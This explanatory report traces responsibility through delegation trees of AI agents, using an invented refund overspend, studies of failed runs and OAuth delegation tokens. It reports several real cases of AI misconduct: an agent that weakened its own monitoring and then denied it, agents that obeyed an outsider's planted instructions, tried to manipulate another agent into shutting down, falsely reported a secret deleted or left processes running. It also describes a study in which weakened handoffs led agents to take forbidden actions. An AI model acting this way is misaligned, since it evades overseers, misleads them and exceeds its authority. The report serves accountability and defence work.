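# Accountability and responsibility when AI agents spawn sub-agents

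## What a delegation tree is and what an investigator asks of it

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching files, running commands, sending messages or making payments. The computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Ordinary software follows steps that programmers fixed in advance, whereas an agent works out its steps as it goes. In many current products, an agent can create a second agent and give it part of the work.

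An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, creates other agents to do the parts and combines their results. The agents it creates are sub-agents, and they may create sub-agents of their own. A delegation tree shows who created whom, with the person who gave the task at the root. A delegation chain is one path through the tree, from that person down to the agent that acted. A handoff is any point at which one agent passes instructions, data or results to another. A principal is the person, company or agent on whose behalf an agent acts, so an orchestrator has a principal above it and is also the principal of the agents below it.

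The arrangement is now common, at least in tools for writing software. The developer Simon Willison (March 2026) described sub-agents as widely supported in coding agents and linked to several makers' documentation. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that whoever delegates a task assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. Current products divide tasks and assign authority fairly smoothly, but responsibility is much less settled. Following one delegation from start to finish helps show why.

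### How an agent creates a sub-agent

According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the model, Claude, normally decides when to delegate. Claude compares the task with short descriptions of the available sub-agents and delegates when one fits. A user can insist on a particular sub-agent, but Claude still writes the instructions that the sub-agent receives. By contrast, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, created sub-agents in mid-2026 only if the user explicitly asked for them, according to OpenAI's guide *Subagents*.

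Next come the instructions. A sub-agent in Claude Code normally starts with a fresh context, the context being all the text that a model has in front of it when it works. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build their own applications on the same machinery, lists what that context leaves out: the parent's conversation, the results of the parent's tool calls and the parent's own standing instructions. The sub-agent does get a description of its role, the project's general instruction files and its tools. But the only content that the parent itself passes down is one block of text, the prompt. If the sub-agent needs to know about an earlier decision, the parent has to write that decision into the prompt. (There is an exception, the "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.)

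A Claude Code sub-agent inherits nearly all the tools of the main conversation unless a developer narrows the list, and it can share the parent's live connections to outside services. If the user has switched the main conversation into a mode that skips requests for permission, the sub-agent runs in that mode too, and Claude Code ignores any stricter setting in the sub-agent's definition. By default, sub-agents in OpenAI's service for running agents also inherit the external tools the developer has configured and the credentials for those tools, and they work on the same files as the agent that created them. Developers can choose to restrict a sub-agent, for instance by letting it read files but not change them.

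Under these defaults, a sub-agent receives access automatically, but the only information it receives about the wider task is what its creator writes down. It can easily be able to spend money without being told what the money is for, how much is left or who else is spending it.

The sub-agent then works, often alongside others. By default, Claude Code allows 20 sub-agents to run at once and three layers of them below the main conversation, with no limit on the total number in a session. In Anthropic's words, "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents." OpenAI's guide *Multi-agent* describes a beta feature for developers that has no fixed limit on depth and names each agent by its position in the tree. The top agent is /root, and /root/reviewer/tester is a tester that the reviewer created.

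When a sub-agent finishes, only its final message goes back to the agent that created it. In Claude Code, the message arrives under a header that marks it as coming from the sub-agent and not carrying the user's authority. The parent may then shorten it again in its own answer. With three layers of sub-agents, the user may read a summary of a summary of a summary. Each sub-agent's searches, commands and abandoned attempts stay in its trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Claude Code keeps this trace in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

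### The refund case

In an invented example, an employee of a retailer asks an orchestrator to refund customers whose deliveries came late, spending at most €5,000 in total. The orchestrator first spawns a research sub-agent to work out what each customer should get. The sub-agent finds an outdated refund policy and applies it, which makes every refund three times the current amount.

The orchestrator accepts the list of refunds and spawns three payment sub-agents, each with a third of the customers. It copies the full €5,000 spending limit into each prompt instead of dividing it by three. All three sub-agents use the orchestrator's payment key, the credential that the payment provider accepts as proof of authority to pay.

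```
employee
└── orchestrator
    ├── research sub-agent     applies the outdated policy
    ├── payment sub-agent 1    limit €5,000, pays €4,500
    ├── payment sub-agent 2    limit €5,000, pays €4,500
    └── payment sub-agent 3    limit €5,000, pays €4,500
```

Each payment sub-agent pays €4,500, which is within the limit in its prompt, and the company spends €13,500 in total. Under the current policy, each would have paid €1,500, for a total of €4,500, which is well within what the employee allowed.

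The company's spending exceeded the employee's limit by €8,500 and the amount due under the current policy by €9,000, which are different harms. If the orchestrator had divided the limit properly, the payment sub-agents would have stopped at about €1,667 each and the budget would have held, but some customers would still have received three times the right refund and others nothing. If the research sub-agent had used the current policy, the copied limits would have done no damage this time, and probably nobody would have noticed them.

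Every payment used a valid key and stayed within a written limit. No outsider attacked the system, and no agent forged a message. Each of the three payment sub-agents started with a fresh context, so it had no record of the other two or of the words "in all".

### Four questions about one loss

People will disagree about who is responsible for the overspend, and often they are answering different questions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* discusses. The captain is responsible for the ship's safety because of his job, responsible for its loss because his drinking caused it, and responsible in court because the law makes him pay. Hart distinguished four senses of the word: role responsibility, causal responsibility, liability, and the mental capacity to be responsible at all. A slightly different division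 is more useful for a delegation tree, where an investigator needs to know which agent executed the act, which agents caused the outcome, which were at fault, and which person or company answers for it.

Execution is the simplest of these. The three payment sub-agents executed the payments, €4,500 each, but the investigator needs records to establish this. All the payment requests used the orchestrator's key, so the payment provider's records cannot distinguish the sub-agents from one another or from the orchestrator. Only the company's own logs can do that, if it kept them. Even then, knowing which agent executed a payment explains little. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not that a different agent had given it the task. An investigator with that log can identify the immediate executor but cannot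 trace the chain back up. In the refund case, such a log would point to the payment sub-agents, which followed their instructions.

The traditional legal test for causation is the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a 2020 U.S. Supreme Court case on employment discrimination, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that judges should change one fact, keep the rest the same, and check whether the outcome changes. He added that events often have several but-for causes, as when two cars collide because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn.

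The broken budget has several too. Change the research sub-agent's choice of policy, and the total falls to €4,500. Change the orchestrator's handling of the limit, and the total stays at or below €5,000. Both are but-for causes. So is the employee's request, since without it nobody would have paid anything, and that already suggests that being a cause is a long way from being to blame. The payment sub-agents are more awkward. Take away any one of them and the other two still pay €9,000, so none of them passes the test alone, although together they paid out every euro. (Formal tests of causation exist for just this sort of case.)

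An agent is at fault if it fell short of what it should have done, given what it controlled and the information available to it. For software, fault can mean a departure from an instruction or standard that an engineer can name and correct, without any moral blame. The orchestrator is most at fault here because only it had both the employee's words "in all" and the information that it was creating three payment sub-agents. The research sub-agent is harder to judge because its fault depends on what it found. If the current policy was in the same folder with a later date, it should have used that one. If the company had left only the old policy on file, the fault more plausibly lies with the people who maintain the files.

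The payment sub-agents look innocent because, although they controlled the payments, their prompts gave them no reason to doubt the amounts. However, Tomašev and colleagues argue that current AI systems have a broad "zone of indifference", a term from the study of human organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They say a model tends to comply with any request that does not trip a safety rule, so errors pass easily down a long chain. They want agents that can recognise an ambiguous request and then challenge it or ask a human. By that standard, a better payment sub-agent might have asked whether its €5,000 was a share or the whole amount. It is odd, though, to fault an agent for lacking a habit that nobody built into it, and the complaint seems to apply more to its designers.

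The investigator still has to identify the person or company responsible for the loss. None of the five agents has money to repay it, so the candidates are outside the software: the employee who assigned the task, the company that deployed the agents, the developers of the framework that copied credentials so freely, and the provider of the underlying model. The same candidates appear in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of misbehaving agents. People around the agents often treated an agent's owner as the responsible party, but the agents did not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner. When agents triggered one another's behaviour, responsibility spread across owners, users and system designers.

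An investigator can sometimes determine who is accountable without answering the other questions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to company law as a model for groups of agents in which no single agent is fully responsible. Company law treats a firm as a single legal entity and assigns liability to it rather than to its individual employees. Under a rule like that, the retailer would bear the €13,500 whichever sub-agent had erred. The retailer would still need to know what to repair, and to recover money from a supplier, it would have to show that the supplier's part of the system failed. The paper also calls for reliable ways to identify every agent that contributed to a harmful action.

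### Accountability and the evidence behind it

Attribution means identifying which agent or step did something or caused it, so it covers execution and causation but not fault. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. A company can be liable for a loss even if it cannot attribute the loss to a particular agent. An engineer can also trace a loss to the exact step that caused it when no one is legally liable.

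Accountability is wider and means that someone can determine whether a system complied with its rules and can make a person or company answer for a violation. Nian and colleagues distinguish it from auditability, which means that a system keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible, and from auditing, which means reconstructing events from that evidence. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and they set out five conditions that the evidence must meet.

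The refund case supports the claim. Suppose the retailer had kept only the orchestrator's closing message, which accurately reported that all refunds had gone out and that each payment sub-agent had stayed within its limit. The accounts department would see that €13,500 had left the bank and could hold the employee to account for a €5,000 budget, but nobody could tell from the message that the policy was out of date or that the orchestrator had copied the limit three times.

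A record of permissions would not close the gap either. Nian and colleagues note that recent work on delegation between agents mostly addresses who is permitted to act, and that tracing who caused an outcome along a chain of agents is still largely an open problem. In the refund case, all three payment sub-agents had a valid key and a written limit, so a check of permissions alone would have passed them.

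## How the cause of a harm gets lost between agents

The payment records in the refund case contain nothing suspicious, because both errors happened before any money moved. An investigator therefore has to work backwards through the handoffs.

An error's origin is the step where it starts. A carrier is a step that passes the error on without correcting it, and the symptom is the step where the harm shows. Investigations usually begin at the symptom, because that is where somebody notices the missing money or data. In the refund case, the orchestrator is a carrier of one error and the origin of the other.

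| Agent | Outdated policy | Copied spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Research sub-agent | Origin | No part in the limit, though its inflated amounts made the copying matter |
| Orchestrator | Carrier | Origin |
| Payment sub-agents | Symptom | Symptom, but only when someone adds up all three |

New evidence could change these placements. If only the old policy was on file, the first error started outside the delegation tree and the research sub-agent just passed it on. But passing on an error does not excuse an agent. The orchestrator was the only agent that had both the employee's €5,000 limit and the list of refunds, which totalled €13,500. It could have stopped the payments by adding up the list.

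*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experimental case in which agents worked in a chain to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance, and the chain ended with a confident figure.

### Instructions that change on the way down

An orchestrator has to reword the user's request for each sub-agent, and a requirement can drop out or change in the process. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates loss, where a requirement disappears or weakens with no attacker involved, from tampering, where someone changes it on purpose. The final decision can look the same in both cases. The copied spending limit is a loss. All three payment sub-agents received the figure of €5,000, and only the words "in all" were missing.

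*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, describes an actual case in which an orchestrator building a contract-review tool delegated the programming to a coding sub-agent. The sub-agent received only what the orchestrator wrote in each call. The orchestrator had the name of the data field that would contain the contract but never passed it on, so the sub-agent guessed. Its code looked for the file under three other names, and the finished tool never read the contract. Anyone who examined only the code would have blamed the sub-agent rather than the orchestrator.

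*AppSci-Bench* distinguishes three kinds of failure. In a hand-off loss, the orchestrator had the field name but left it out of the sub-agent's prompt. In the other two, the orchestrator never obtained the name, or the sub-agent received it and still got it wrong. Telling these apart requires the orchestrator's context and every prompt it sent. Hand-off loss affected 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), mostly in compliance review. Affected builds there averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The definition covers only missing field names, so the total loss of context is probably higher, and *AppSci-Bench* describes most of it as hard to measure.

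*PerspectiveGap* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write instructions for sub-agents, describes prompts that looked clean but lacked the background a sub-agent needed to do or judge the work. An investigator who read only the prompt would not spot the omission, because finding it requires comparing the prompt with what the orchestrator knew. Models also confused which agent owned which file, for instance by sending instructions about the solution file to the agents in charge of the plan.

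A handoff can also mention a requirement but make it seem optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vendor summary that nobody may send before a security review. A reviewer agent notes that the approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

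The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations, and in every episode the reviewer had correctly identified what was blocking the action. A second model call then rewrote the finding as a prescribed type of handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. When the handoff kept the finding unchanged, the last agent never chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the next agent to resolve the missing approval, the requirement was weakened in 76.7% of cases and the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened the requirement more often, in 97.2% of cases, but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9%.

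These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the experimenters imposed the style of rewriting and the last agent had a standing policy of proceeding despite a mere caveat. Damaged handoffs often do no visible harm, which is a more useful result for an investigator. Light summarising weakened a quarter of the requirements without producing any forbidden actions. In a further test, an instruction to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were as damaged as before. A company could therefore run a system for months with the same fault in its instructions, and a clean history would be weak evidence that the instructions were sound.

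Preserving the handoff exactly does not solve this either. Chen and colleagues had the orchestrator list the user's requirements and had ordinary software sign the list cryptographically, so that any later change would show. This stopped tampering in transit, but when they inserted a single hostile line before the orchestrator drew up its list, the rate of decisions that broke a requirement rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with one model and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another. In every one of those decisions, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. A signed copy of the prompt "limit €5,000" would prove that the payment sub-agent received those words from the orchestrator, but someone would still need the employee's original message to find the error.

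### Reports that leave things out on the way up

Information can also disappear when a sub-agent reports back. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested this on simulated bank cases in which an analyst agent checks a customer against money laundering rules. They ran the same 100 cases with one agent doing everything, with a pipeline of three agents, and with an orchestrator that saw only its sub-agents' written reports. For cases where a relevant fact had to cross two handoffs, they counted how often an agent found the fact but it was lost in the handoffs.

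| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

The single agent lost nothing because it had no handoffs. The gap between the two models suggests that better models write better reports. Both models are well behind the best current ones, so the high figures probably do not apply to those. The counts are also small, and only 8 of 596 runs handled the whole case correctly.

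Two of the cases show how misleading the symptom can be when, in Li and Wang's words, "The component that violates is not the component that failed." In one, an agent discovers a hidden owner behind a company. If its report omits the owner, the orchestrator never screens that person and lets a risky customer through. In the other, a customer shares a name with a politician, and an agent establishes that the date of birth and nationality do not match. If the report omits this, the orchestrator escalates an innocent person's case. In both cases, the orchestrator breaks the bank's rules because the agent's report is incomplete.

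The research sub-agent's report to the orchestrator is just as sparse, with only a list of customers and amounts. Its trace would show which policy file it opened, the file's date, and whether a newer version was in the same folder. Once the trace is gone, nobody can tell whether the error started with the sub-agent or with the company's files.

### Shared keys, shared files and agents that no longer exist

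The shared payment key already hides which sub-agent paid whom, and retries make this worse. Suppose payment sub-agent 2 had lost its connection after refunding half its customers, and the orchestrator had created a replacement with the same prompt. The replacement would refund everyone on the list and truthfully report that it paid each customer once, but half of them would have received two refunds under the same key. If the company logged only completed tasks, its logs would have no record of the first sub-agent, and the second refund would look like the provider's error.

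Shared files and message channels cause similar problems, and *Agents of Chaos* has the most detailed case studies. Six agents had their own email accounts, storage and freedom to run commands, and were connected to Discord, a group messaging service. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The eleven resulting case studies show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. The agents were peers with human owners rather than sub-agents of one another, but they triggered one another's actions through the kinds of channels that sub-agents also share.

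In the most relevant case, a researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit the document. Later edits added a list of banned members and "holidays" with instructions attached. Ash obeyed, removing people from the server and emailing another agent, Flux, to try to manipulate it into shutting down. It also gave the link to a third agent without being asked.

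The harm appeared in Ash's actions, but it began with an edit to a document on an outside website. Ash's memory contained only the link, so an investigator who followed it would see the current version of the document, which might no longer contain the instructions. Only the document's edit history could establish what Ash had read. If the third agent had also begun removing people, its records would have pointed to Ash, which was only an intermediary.

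Two other incidents involved the shared channel. Flux once read its own earlier messages, mistook them for the work of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. An agent in that state would give a confused account of who had said what. In a separate test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure usage). Late in such an exchange, the immediate cause of each message is the one before it, while the original instruction is more than a week old and came from someone who has since left the conversation.

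Some processes keep running after the agent's task ends. The agent Ash was asked to monitor a file, started two background scripts with no stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete. Anyone who found those scripts a month later would see what they were doing but not who had asked for them. Short-lived sub-agents create the opposite problem, because they are gone by the time anyone asks about their work.

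### Harm that exists only in the sum

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, every requirement tested covered settings that two different sub-agents controlled, so neither could satisfy it alone. The €5,000 spending limit raises the same problem, because none of the three payment sub-agents could keep the company within it without knowing what the other two were spending.

The experimental system, however, had a final agent that merged the proposals before anything took effect, so the combined result could be checked in one place. In the refund case, each sub-agent's payments took effect immediately. If the three worked at the same speed, the company passed its limit when each sub-agent had spent about €1,667, barely a third of its own ceiling. No single trace shows when this happened. The payment provider could have seen it, though, because all the payments were made under one shared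 key, even though that key hid which sub-agent had made each payment.

### What studies of failed runs have found

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the first broad attempt to classify such failures from evidence. Six expert annotators helped develop the classification, and the collection grew to 1,642 traces, drawn from seven multi-agent frameworks. The classification has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents (for instance, one ignoring what another has told it), and poor checking of results. A language model did much of the labelling, and its labels matched the experts' with 94% accuracy, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which reused the classification.

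Under this scheme, the orchestrator's failure to add up the refunds would count as poor checking, and the copied limit would more likely count as a fault between agents. However, the labels describe what went wrong, and Cemri and colleagues warn that behaviour that looks the same can have different root causes. A payment sub-agent that overspends may have misread its prompt, or it may have followed a bad prompt exactly.

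Later work has mostly kept the three groups of failures while showing that their proportions depend on the system. *Ask Your Advisor* studied agents that can consult a stronger model. On a benchmark of software repairs, poor checking was still common, and agents often ignored advice when something outside the agent decided when it should consult. On a second benchmark, with a different kind of task, failures between agents were less prominent. Some types of failure can occur only when agents communicate, so a system with few handoffs will tend to have fewer of them even if its agents are no better. Some failures also don't fit the classification neatly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a group of agents that drifted towards a middle estimate as they tried to agree, which matched no single type.

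A failure can have more than one cause. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answer a question and revise their answers after reading one another's. They allowed each failure several labels, because a debate might begin with misused evidence and end with the agents agreeing too early. For comparison, they examined 500 debates that reached the right answer, and 91.2% contained at least one error.

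Finding a mistake in a trace does not establish what caused the harm. Errors of reasoning appeared in 35% of the successful debates and 35% of the failed ones, but a mistaken view of the problem persisted in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures. The agents that passed a mistake along therefore mattered at least as much as the agent that made it. The comparison has limits, because the payment sub-agents never had the chance to object, as agents in a debate do. Still, it is evidence against ending an investigation at the first mistake.

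People do not fully agree on where the first mistake is. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience independently read traces of failed runs and marked the earliest step at which the evidence supported a repair. All three chose the same step in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. This agreement is fairly good, but annotators can choose only among recorded steps. If the step where the error began was not recorded, they may well agree on a later step that only passed it on.

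### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

When the records don't show what caused a harm, an investigator can still ask the agent, but its answer may be false. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it to the user, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An investigator who believed the denial would have ruled out the agent that weakened the monitoring.

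The answer can also be accurate but useless, like the orchestrator's closing message in the refund case. The surrounding software recorded which agent made each call, so Li and Wang could establish which one had acted without relying on the agents' own accounts.

A false report does further damage when other agents act on it. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a secret and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. Under pressure, it offered to reset its whole email setup, and did so after the researcher confirmed. It then reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. If Ash had been a sub-agent, its report would have gone to an orchestrator, which might then have told others that the secret was safe.

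There does not yet seem to be a well-documented public incident in which a sub-agent, rather than the agent a person was using, did serious damage. Such incidents may have gone unrecognised. ABC News, for example, refers to "an AI agent" without saying whether a person or another agent created it. The contract-review tool is a clear example of a sub-agent producing the faulty part, but it comes from a benchmark and harmed nobody.

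Even with a single agent, several parties could be blamed for the lost email setup. *Agents of Chaos* lists the owner, the researcher who asked for the deletion, the agent Ash, the framework's developers and the model's provider, and does not choose among them. But the sequence of events was clear, because the researcher's requests and Ash's replies survived in full. With an orchestrator in between, Ash's question about whether to go ahead might have gone to another agent, and the person with the secret might never have seen it.

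## Credentials that record who delegated authority to whom

In the refund case, all three payment sub-agents used the orchestrator's key, so the payment provider saw one customer making every payment. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, identity specialists at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn against this practice in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post about AI agents. They say shared credentials leave gaps in accountability, above all in fields such as payments, where a company may have to prove who made a transaction. An ordinary key to an online service doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has it can use it. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

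If each agent had its own credentials, the provider's records would show €4,500 from each of the three agents. That would settle who made the payments, and the evidence would come from a company with no stake in the retailer's internal dispute. The retailer could also cut off one sub-agent without stopping the others. If payment sub-agent 2 had crashed and the orchestrator had replaced it, the replacement would have its own identity, and the double refunds would appear as payments by two different agents.

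This only works if each identifier belongs to one running sub-agent. A developer who writes a single definition for "payment agent" might well register a single identity for it, and all three copies would then look alike again. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes the same problem in existing systems, which often infer who is acting from an application's registration with a service. That inference fails when several agents share one registration.

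The provider also needs to know whom an agent is working for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines authenticated delegation as letting outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific actions. The user creates a digital authorisation for a particular agent, and the service checks it, much as a calendar application gets permission to read someone's appointments. In the refund case, though, the employee never dealt with payment sub-agent 2 and probably didn't know it existed, so the provider would need evidence of how the employee's authority reached that sub-agent through the orchestrator.

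### Tokens and signatures

An access token is a piece of data that a program presents to a service to show what the program is allowed to do. An authorization server issues these tokens under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one application act for a user at another. Many are JSON Web Tokens, which contain a short list of named statements called claims. The claims typically include who issued the token, which service it is for, whose authority it represents and when it expires.

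The server signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. It computes a signature from the token's contents using a private key, which it keeps secret. The payment provider then uses the matching public key, which anyone can have, to check that the signature fits the contents. If an agent changed €5,000 to €50,000, the check would fail. The signature proves only that someone with the private key signed those contents. They may already have been wrong at that point, like some of the signed lists in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

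Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Sub-agents often share files, so if payment sub-agent 1 found another sub-agent's token in a shared folder and used it, the provider's records would name the wrong agent. A stricter kind of token works only if the agent proves with each request that it has a particular private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. But sub-agents that run on one machine with the same access to files may be able to read one another's private keys too, so this protection depends largely on where the company stores the keys.

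### The actor claim in OAuth Token Exchange

The existing standard for passing authority along is RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2020. The standard describes how a program trades one token for another that suits the next service it has to call.

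When A impersonates B, A receives B's rights and the service can't tell the two apart. When B delegates to A, A keeps its own identity and the token shows that A is acting for B. Using a shared payment key amounts to impersonation.

A delegation request to the authorization server contains one token for the party delegating its authority and another for the agent that will act. The second token is optional, but without it the result can only be impersonation. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have sub-agents that no outside service can detect.

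If the request does include both, the server can put the acting agent into a claim called "act", for actor, and nest any earlier actors inside it. A shortened token for payment sub-agent 2 might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "sub": "employee-204",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-sub-agent-2",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
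    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines give the token's issuer and the service it is for. The employee is the subject, the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" identifies the agent acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. In a longer chain, the earliest agent would be the most deeply nested.

Jones and colleagues require services to base the decision to accept a token only on its main claims and the current actor, which is the outermost one in the nested list. They describe earlier actors as "informational only", and these are listed for people who investigate later. When deciding whether to allow a payment, the provider could refuse a token because it doesn't accept payment sub-agent 2, but not because of the orchestrator's place in the list.

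The record names the agents but doesn't show what each one allowed the next to do. The standard also ties the new token only loosely to the old one, and leaves each implementation to decide whether cancelling the old token cancels the new one. If the employee noticed the mistake halfway through and the company cancelled the orchestrator's token, the sub-agents' tokens might keep working.

### Recording the terms of each handoff

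Several engineers have proposed fuller records as Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless updated. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in the actor claim. The claim doesn't include the limits that applied at each handoff, the authorization server writes it without any proof from the delegating agent, and the process has no step where the user can be asked for consent.

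The proposed remedy is a second claim, "delegation_chain", which sits beside "act" and holds one record per handoff, newest first. Each record must contain the time, the server's signature, and the identifiers of the agent that delegated authority and the agent that received it. It may also contain the permissions, a policy that a computer can enforce, a plain-language summary and a reference to the user's original authorisation. A signature by the delegating agent is recommended but optional.

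The orchestrator's optional signature matters a good deal to an investigator. Without it, someone who broke into the server could invent a delegation that the orchestrator never made. The signature also makes it hard for the orchestrator's operator to deny the delegation later. Three records signed with the orchestrator's key, each with a limit of €5,000, would be strong evidence that the limit was already wrong when the orchestrator delegated, and that the payment sub-agents didn't misread a smaller figure.

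However, the records might not contain the figure. Liu and colleagues expect typical deployments to leave out the detailed policy and rely on OAuth scopes, which are short labels for types of access. A scope such as "make payments" doesn't include an amount, so the signatures would only confirm the known fact that the orchestrator let three agents make payments.

The reference to the original authorisation addresses a different problem, which is that the words "in all" were lost between the employee and the sub-agents. An investigator could follow the reference back and compare the original instruction with the one the sub-agents received. But the draft lets each company choose the reference's format, and the comparison depends on what the consent record contains. If the record contains only "refunds, €5,000", it will not show that "in all" was dropped.

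Liu and colleagues also let the server pause a delegation and ask the user to approve it, for instance when an agent delegates to a new agent for the first time or when the action is risky. An employee who saw three requests for €5,000 in a row might have spotted the mistake. But asking about each new agent could produce a request for every sub-agent created, and Fisher and Galluzzo warn in NIST's post that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking. One request listing all three sub-agents and the total would probably work better than three separate ones.

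The draft covers only linear chains. Suppose the retailer had a second orchestrator for complaints, and both orchestrators used the same payment agent, one for refunds and the other for goodwill payments. If the agent drew on both grants for a single payment, no single chain would record all of its authority. Liu and colleagues leave such converging paths to future extensions. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that works with the whole network of delegations. When someone cancels one delegation in VERA, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path to it remains valid.

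### Checking that authority never widens

Attenuation means giving a sub-agent no more authority than its creator holds. Liu and colleagues require it at each handoff. In *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, Asor (2026) describes how the payment provider can check it without contacting an authorization server.

Asor's proposal links the tokens with hashes. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different string. Each child token contains the hash of its parent's exact contents. An agent therefore can't pretend that its token came from a parent that grants more authority, because the hash wouldn't match.

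Each token lists the actions it permits, where the agent may perform them, and limits such as a maximum. A child's authority counts as a subset of its parent's only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Every permission in the child falls under a permission of the same type in the parent, with no additional actions or targets.
2. Every limit in the parent has a counterpart in the child that is at least as strict.
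3. No limit in the parent is missing from the child, because a missing limit means no limit.
4. The child expires no later than the parent.
5. The child doesn't allow a longer chain than the parent does.

If the orchestrator's token has a cap of €5,000, a sub-agent's token must also have a cap, which cannot be higher than €5,000.

When an agent asks for a payment, it presents the whole chain of tokens, and the provider goes through eight steps, refusing the request at the first failure:

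1. Check the signature on every token, and check the first token against a key that the provider trusts.
2. Compute the hash of each parent and compare it with the one in the child.
3. Check that the tokens are numbered in order and that the chain is within the permitted length.
4. Apply the subset rule to each parent and child.
5. Check that every token is currently valid and that none outlasts its parent.
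6. Require proof that the agent has the private key that goes with the last token.
7. Check a list of cancelled tokens.
8. Check that the requested payment is within the limits of the last token.

Only the list of cancelled tokens comes from outside, and the provider can use a stored copy. If that copy is out of date, the provider may accept a token the company has already cancelled. Asor addresses this by making tokens expire quickly, within seconds or minutes for agents at the end of a chain.

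The scheme protects against an agent that goes wrong. If hostile instructions planted in a customer's email led a sub-agent to attempt a €50,000 payment, a valid token with a €5,000 cap would still stop it. However, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a language model may be choosing the permissions. The cryptography keeps the model's choice within a limit but doesn't ensure that the choice is sensible.

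Asor's draft also requires the first token to match a trusted key but doesn't specify whose key must sign the later ones, which matters in an investigation. If a central server signs them, they show that the server issued three grants, but the investigator still has to establish that the orchestrator asked for them. The draft *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the delegating program signs the new token with its own key, which would tie the copied limits directly to the orchestrator.

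### Three valid tokens that allow €15,000

If the retailer had adopted Asor's scheme, the orchestrator would have received a token with a cap of €5,000 and created three child tokens, copying the cap into each. The provider would have compared each child token with its parent.

| Token | Cap | Parent's cap | Subset check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment sub-agent 1 | €5,000 | €5,000 | Pass |
| Payment sub-agent 2 | €5,000 | €5,000 | Pass |
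| Payment sub-agent 3 | €5,000 | €5,000 | Pass |
| All three together | €15,000 | €5,000 | None |

Every check gives the right answer, and the sub-agents can still spend three times the budget. The trouble is that the rule looks at one parent and one child at a time. If the parent's cap is B and its n children have caps b₁ to bₙ, the subset rule requires

bᵢ ≤ B for every child i,

whereas keeping to the budget requires

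b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

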